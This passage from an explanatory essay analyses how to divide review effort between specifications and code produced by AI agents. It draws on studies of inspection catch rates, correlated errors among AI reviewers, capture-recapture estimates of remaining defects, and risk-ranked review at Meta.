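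The study had only one curator, and the models' evidence may have biased that person's judgment. It also examined only disagreements between the models and the database. Because the models agreed closely with one another, the audit would have missed mistakes they shared with the database. Still, the models cost only $3 to $9 per 1,000 records, or roughly $6,000 to $18,000 for all of PubChem's two million tests.

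A disagreement between a model and a label doesn't show which is wrong, and sometimes the fault is in the instructions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose reading five to ten documents for each common type of disagreement and comparing them with the codebook, the written rules for assigning labels:

| What the reader finds | Source of the disagreement | Response |
|---|---|---|
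| The rule clearly supports the existing label | The model | Improve the model or prompt |
| The rule supports the model, or similar documents have different labels | The reference label | Re-examine the labels |
| The rule is unclear or contradicts itself | The codebook | Clarify the wording |
| Only a new rule could settle the case | The concept itself | Leave the decision to experts |

Tai and Li tried this on a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan. One rule told coders to label an event an assassination when someone found a body with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had targeted the victim. Tai and Li revised the rule to require evidence of targeting and clarified when to use the category "Other". The model's F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on reports they had not used to find the problem. They left another weak category unchanged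 because its reference labels were inconsistent. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels.

A higher score means only that the model now matches the existing labels more closely, and those labels may be wrong. A clarification that helps one model can also hurt another. In a second codebook, about politicians claiming credit for the results of European summits, a revision designed for Gemma raised Gemma's score on the target category but lowered Llama's.

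Human coders can have the same trouble with written rules. For the summit codebook, Tai and Li cite an agreement score of 0.78 among the original coders, who had trained together, and about 0.43 among independent coders who had only the published text. The original team probably settled many borderline cases in discussion without recording the decisions, so a later auditor, human or AI, may be unable to tell an error from an unwritten convention.

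## Models of where checking effort pays

A team has limited time to divide between checking its specifications and checking its code. Nobody seems to have measured how much benefit an hour of checking brings for each kind of AI-introduced error. But a simple model shows which measurements a team would need to decide how to divide its time, and how much that decision depends on how long errors go undetected.

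### The value of an hour

The gross value of an hour of checking is a sum over the types of error it can find:

$$V=\sum_i c_i\,(d_i L_i+r_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of errors of type $i$ that an hour of checking catches, $d_i$ is the damage one such error does per year, $L_i$ is the number of years the error would otherwise remain, and $r_i$ is the extra cost of repairing it late instead of now. Subtracting the cost of the hour gives the net value.

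If late repairs cost no more than early ones, $r_i$ is zero, but the value is still proportional to $L_i$. The dispute over repair costs therefore doesn't determine whether latency matters.

The remaining life $L_i$ depends on what else the team does, because another check might find the error next week. It can be longer for old errors than for new ones. Qu's figures imply that a Linux bug still unfixed after a year lasted about three more years on average, versus 2.1 years for a new one. Catching the old bug therefore shortens its life by more, although a bug that nobody has run into may do less damage per year.

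The closest published model is in Wagner's *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006). It multiplies the chance that a check finds a fault by the chance that the fault would cause a failure in use, and by the resulting repair cost and damage. The model has no term for time, so a fault that does harm for three years counts the same as one that users report on the first day, unless someone adjusts the damage figure by hand.

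Wagner also tested which inputs most influenced the return from checking, using an imaginary program of 1,000 lines. The type of artifact containing the error, such as a requirements document or code, accounted for 47% of the variation on its own, followed by the effort spent at 12%. He had no data on how errors are distributed across artifact types, so he treated every type as equally likely. He also left out damage for lack of data. The ranking is more useful for deciding what researchers should measure than for deciding what a team should check.

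### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a reviewer can spend an hour looking for one of three types of error. All the figures below are invented, and costs are in reviewer-hours:

| Type of error | Caught per hour | Damage per year | Years it would remain | Extra late repair | Gross value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor code issues | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 × (1 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 1.2 |
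| Silent logic errors | 0.2 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.2 × (40 × 0.25 + 2) = 2.4 |
| Specification errors | 0.1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 × (30 × 2 + 10) = 7.0 |

Subtracting the hour spent checking leaves net values of 0.2, 1.4 and 6 hours. Counting errors would favor a reviewer who finds 20 minor issues over one who finds a single specification error in the same time. If late repair took no extra time, the gross values would be 0.2, 2 and 6 hours. The order would be the same, but looking for minor issues would take more time than it saved.

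If an AI tool sweeps the specifications every six months and finds every error, an error lasts three months on average. The value of an hour of specification review then falls to 0.1 × (30 × 0.25 + 10) = 1.75, and checking for silent logic errors becomes the first priority. Specification review is still worth the hour, but only because it avoids extra repair work. Without that benefit, its value would be 0.75, less than the hour spent. The dispute over how much extra repair work late detection causes therefore matters more when latency is short.

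Any real sweep will miss some errors. If the sweep finds a share $q$ of the specification errors and the rest last two years, their average remaining life is $0.25q+2(1-q)$. Logic errors then take priority only if $q$ is above about 88%. The best repository audit by Paina and colleagues found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, though these were bugs in code rather than in specifications. At that rate, an hour of specification review would still be worth 5.9 hours.

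The reviewer shouldn't spend every hour on specifications either, because they will find the easiest errors first and then fewer with each further hour. In the original example, switching to logic errors makes sense once specification review has slowed from one error every ten hours to one every 29.

The formula also assumes that damage accumulates steadily. The Moonwell pricing error did no harm for days and then cost $1.78 million in four minutes. For an error like that, the total damage expected before anyone stops it should replace $d_iL_i$.

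### What inspections catch

Researchers have studied the catch rate of human inspection for fifty years. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, describes a formal method he had used at IBM. About four people, led by a trained moderator, first study the material individually. They then meet for at most two hours while one of them paraphrases the design or code aloud. The team records errors without trying to solve them, the author fixes them, and the moderator checks that every fix is complete.

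The insurer Aetna tried inspections on a program of 4,439 statements. They found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found another eight, and none appeared in six months of use. Inspections therefore caught 82% of the known errors, but any that stayed silent for longer than six months would not be counted. The project took 46.5 programmer-days instead of the 62 that an estimating program had predicted, which is weaker evidence of time saved than a comparison with a similar project.

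Fagan also found diminishing returns from successive inspections. On part of an IBM operating system, inspecting the design saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines of code, and inspecting the code saved another 51. A third inspection, after unit testing, took 20 hours more than it saved.

Results elsewhere were usually weaker. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) drew on 68 papers and found that inspections caught a median of 30% of defects, with a range from 8.5% to 92.7%. Inspections found a median of 1.18 defects per hour of work, and the highest rate was almost forty times the lowest. Because results vary this much, a team can't take its catch rate from the literature.

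In the same survey, the median repair takes about one hour after a requirements review and 27.6 hours once the product is in use. If half of the errors that inspectors find would otherwise have reached users, an hour of inspection would save about 15 hours of repair. If a late fix takes only 20 minutes longer, which is roughly the difference for requirements errors in the TSP records, the same hour would save about 12 minutes. Inspection could therefore save much more repair time than it takes, or less, so the decision to inspect has to depend on the damage it prevents.

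Adding inspectors may not help much. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, randomly varied the size and number of inspection teams in 88 inspections at Lucent, a telephone equipment company. Teams had one, two or four reviewers, and some code went through two separate inspections. Neither team size nor a second inspection significantly changed the number of defects found for a given amount of code, but some arrangements took much more calendar time.

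The experiment divided 88 inspections among several arrangements, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers didn't know how many defects each piece of code contained, and they noticed that inspectors often found completely different ones, which suggests that an extra inspector sometimes helped. But if four people find only slightly more defects than one person, they find far fewer per hour of work.

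### Checks that miss the same errors

Two checks that each catch 80% of errors may together catch few more than one does alone. Of every 100 errors, the first check misses 20. If the misses are independent, the second check catches 16 of those 20 and leaves four. If both checks miss the same errors, all 20 remain.

Even two reviewers who have nothing in common will probably miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and both reviewers always catch them, while each catches 60% of the hard ones. Each reviewer catches 80% of errors overall, but together they miss 8%, instead of the 4% they would miss if all errors were equally hard to catch.

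AI reviewers often reach the same verdicts and make the same mistakes. In *Pramana* (2026), three calls to the same model on its least random setting gave identical verdicts, so the extra two calls added nothing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), pooling two models' findings made their overall score worse, because the models found mostly the same bugs and the second added its own false alarms. In 19 of the 150 samples, none of the five models found anything.

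Repeated review can still help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test on 1,000 pull requests in which combining several reviews raised the F1 score by 43.67% in the best case. Much depends on how a team combines the reviews. Keeping every finding catches the most errors but accumulates false alarms, while keeping only the findings that several reviewers share reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

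Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much the errors caught by two models overlap. The test used 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of Claude caught 56 of them, GPT-5.4 caught 64, and both caught 35. Together they caught 85 and missed 65. Two reviewers with the same catch rates would have missed about 54 if their catches were independent.

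Two Claude reviews caught 64 errors between them, compared with the mixed pair's 85. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so these results don't show that teams should always use two different models. Some of the gain over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

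### Estimating how many errors remain

Overlap between reviewers can also help estimate how many errors nobody has found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, give the basic formula:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of errors that two reviewers find working separately, and $m$ is the number they both find. Suppose Ana finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, with 10 in common. Ben found half of Ana's errors, so his catch rate seems to be 50%, and his 15 errors would be half of a total of about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain undetected.

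The estimate is too low if both found the same easy errors. Suppose anybody would have noticed the ten shared errors. Among the harder errors, Ana found ten and Ben found five, with none in common, so the formula would divide by zero. The Chapman estimate avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which gives 11 × 6 ÷ 1 − 1 = 65 hard errors. The total would then be 75 errors, with 50 still to find instead of five. An estimate based on no overlap is extremely rough, but it shows how much the answer depends on whether the errors are equally easy to find.

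Song's experiment shows the same problem, since the true total was known to be 150 errors. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. A team relying on it would have expected 17 more errors when 65 remained.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture-recapture on real inspections of requirements documents. Most underestimated the total number of errors, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some errors to be harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations also recommended that version, but that there was little experience of using it in practice.

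The estimate can also be too high. If Ana reads the first half of a document more closely and Ben the second half, few errors will be found by both, even if together they find nearly all of them. False alarms have a similar effect, since each one adds to a reviewer's count but rarely to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes both problems in an attempt to count the links between parts of a mathematical proof. Anyone using the method with AI reviewers should therefore remove false alarms first.

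Planted errors measure the catch rate more directly, but a precise estimate requires a fairly large number of them. In the earlier example, reviewers found 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 genuine ones. The catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so the total number of genuine errors could be between about 33 and 60.

The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. In Song's experiment, the Claude reviews caught 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the cases of missing functionality. A test made mostly of factual errors would therefore overstate the catch rate of a reviewer who mainly needs to find omissions. Patel and colleagues' pairs of pull requests suggest a better source of errors to plant, since a team can use mistakes that its own developers once made and missed.

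The reviewer shouldn't be told how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), giving GPT-5.4 the correct number raised its score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20.

The share of flaws a tool catches can also depend on when the code is checked. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, tested six tools for detecting security flaws. Tools trained only on code from just before a fix did worse on code from when the flaw was introduced. A tool that does well on a collection of old flaws may therefore catch fewer in new pull requests.

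### Choosing which changes to read

When a team can't read everything, it can try to predict which changes are most likely to contain an error. Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction. According to *KG-Commit* (2026), the standard predictors are a change's size, its spread across files, the history of those files and the developer's experience. Researchers often rank changes by the chance of a defect per unit of reading effort. For example, a 1,000-line change with a 40% chance of a defect would rank below a 50-line change with a 10% chance, because the shorter change has five times the chance of a defect per line.

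Meta uses such a ranking on a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a risk score that can flag 10% of changes and include 60% of those that cause production incidents. A formula from *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns checking the answers of language models, shows what this would leave behind:

$$\text{error rate among unreviewed items}=\pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

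Here $\pi$ is the share of items that are faulty, $R$ is the share of faulty items selected for review, and $b$ is the share of all items selected. If 5% of changes would cause an incident, the rate among the unreviewed 90% would be 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 2.2%. Reviewing a random 10% would leave that rate at 5%.

But a reviewer may still miss the fault in a change selected for review. At the median inspection catch rate of 30%, reviewing the riskiest tenth of changes would stop 18% of the incidents, not 60%.

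Meta also lets automatic checks approve changes that score as low-risk. By the time of the study, the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Developers reverted these changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Because the system accepts only changes that already look safe, one would expect low rates even if the automatic review did nothing. The incident rate does show that the system is reasonably good at selecting changes that are unlikely to cause incidents.

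*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests by agents and could find 69% of the most demanding ones by selecting 20% of the total. Its ranking has a similar limit, because it predicts how much work a pull request will make for reviewers, and a silent error makes no work until somebody notices it.

Qu trained a model to recognise Linux commits that introduce bugs. Among commits from 2024, it caught 92.2% of those that introduced bugs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the rest. The published precision of 98.7% implies that about half of the test commits introduced a bug. If only 10% did, about one flag in ten would be false. Qu warns that the model can't catch logic errors that leave no visible pattern in the code.

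Models like this learn from bugs that somebody has already found, so they are likely to be worst at predicting the ones that stay hidden longest. They also usually predict how likely an error is, not how much damage it would do. Under the value formula, a team should multiply that likelihood by the expected damage and remaining life of the error. A short change to a refund rule might then rank above a long change to a test page. It also helps to read a small random sample of the changes scored as safe, to find errors the ranking misses.

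### Comparing the options

| Option | When it acts | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification review | Before anyone builds on the error | Wrong or missing requirements | Needs someone who knows what the customer wants |
| Review of each change | Before merging | Mistakes visible in the change itself | Cost grows with output |
| Risk-ranked sampling | Before merging | Errors that resemble past ones | Misses errors in changes that look safe |
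| Runtime monitoring | Once the software is in use | Errors that break a measurable rule | Can't detect what nobody thought to measure |
| Periodic re-audit | Months or years later | Errors that earlier checks missed | Damage continues until the audit |
| Provenance records | After someone finds an error | Similar errors from the same source | Catch nothing on their own |

Catching one error in specification review can prevent many later ones. In Wagner's model, a requirements defect can produce several defects in the design, code and tests, and removing it early prevents them all. *The Specification as Quality Gate* adds that an AI reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself. Song's results don't fully support this, because hiding the original request from the reviewers hardly changed the strongest model's score and slightly raised the scores of the two weaker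 ones. But many of his planted errors, such as contradictions within a document, were recognisable without the request, unlike an error such as a flat tax rate where the law requires brackets.

When output grows faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers who check every change give each one less attention. A specification changes less often than the code that implements it, so an hour spent checking the specification covers more of the output.

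Monitoring can take very little effort because a rule, such as one that compares Moonwell's prices with the market, keeps working once someone has written it. Monitoring also helps people find every error it covers sooner, so reviewers can look for others. It is little help in detecting that a report omits some customers, unless someone has an independent count to compare with the report.

Provenance records, which show which tool, prompt or person produced each item, reduce the work that other checks take. If an auditor finds a wrong label in a dataset of 50,000 items, and the record shows that one faulty prompt produced it and 500 other labels, the auditor can check those 500 first. Without the record, the auditor has to either reread everything or hope that the error was a one-off.

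Meta gives its agents prewritten instructions for each type of task and decides how much review a change needs by which set of instructions produced it. Changes can skip human review only if their set has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and has a low rate of reverts and rejections. This rule is sensible for failures that appear quickly, but it can miss those that take longer. If errors surfaced at a constant rate, with the 88-day median in Patel and colleagues' data, only about a fifth of those introduced during a 60-day period would have surfaced by the end of it. Serious incidents probably surface faster.

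### Check now or sweep later?

The best reason to check early is that some of the information needed for checking disappears over time. The person who asked for the work can say today whether blank fields should stay in a table. In two years that person may have left, and everything built since will be consistent with whatever the agent assumed. An early check also prevents irreversible damage, and it doesn't depend on a later sweep that may miss the error or never happen.

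The best argument for waiting to check is that checking gets cheaper and better. Next year's model may find twice as many errors for half the price. A late sweep can also skip code developers have since deleted and use evidence from real users, which matters because agents are far better at repairing errors than noticing them. It covers old human-written material too. Teams can also target their machine time. For example, *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses predicted risk to decide how much extra fuzzing each change gets.

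Sweeps take little human time only if they raise few false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a test in which twelve models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 designs are faulty, the model catches 48 of them, and a person spends ten minutes checking each alarm. That person confirms about 4.3 errors per hour if the model rejects 2% of the correct designs, and about 0.5 per hour if it rejects 59%.

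In the invented example, a reviewer needs five hours to find each silent logic error. Waiting for a free and perfect sweep instead would add two hours of repair, plus damage that accumulates at 40 hours a year. The total stays below five hours only if the sweep comes within about 27 days. A less harmful error could wait much longer, and an error in something nobody uses yet could wait until just before its first use.

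The choice therefore depends on how much damage an error does while the team waits, how much harder the error becomes to repair, and how many errors of that type each check catches per hour, including time spent on false alarms. It also depends on how long errors last without a sweep, which the team can learn only from a random audit.

A team could measure the catch rates by planting errors in a copy of its repository and running both the early review and the sweep on it. It could also count the planted errors that both checks miss. If the sweep catches most of what the early review catches, the team can move reviewers to the types of error that the sweep misses.
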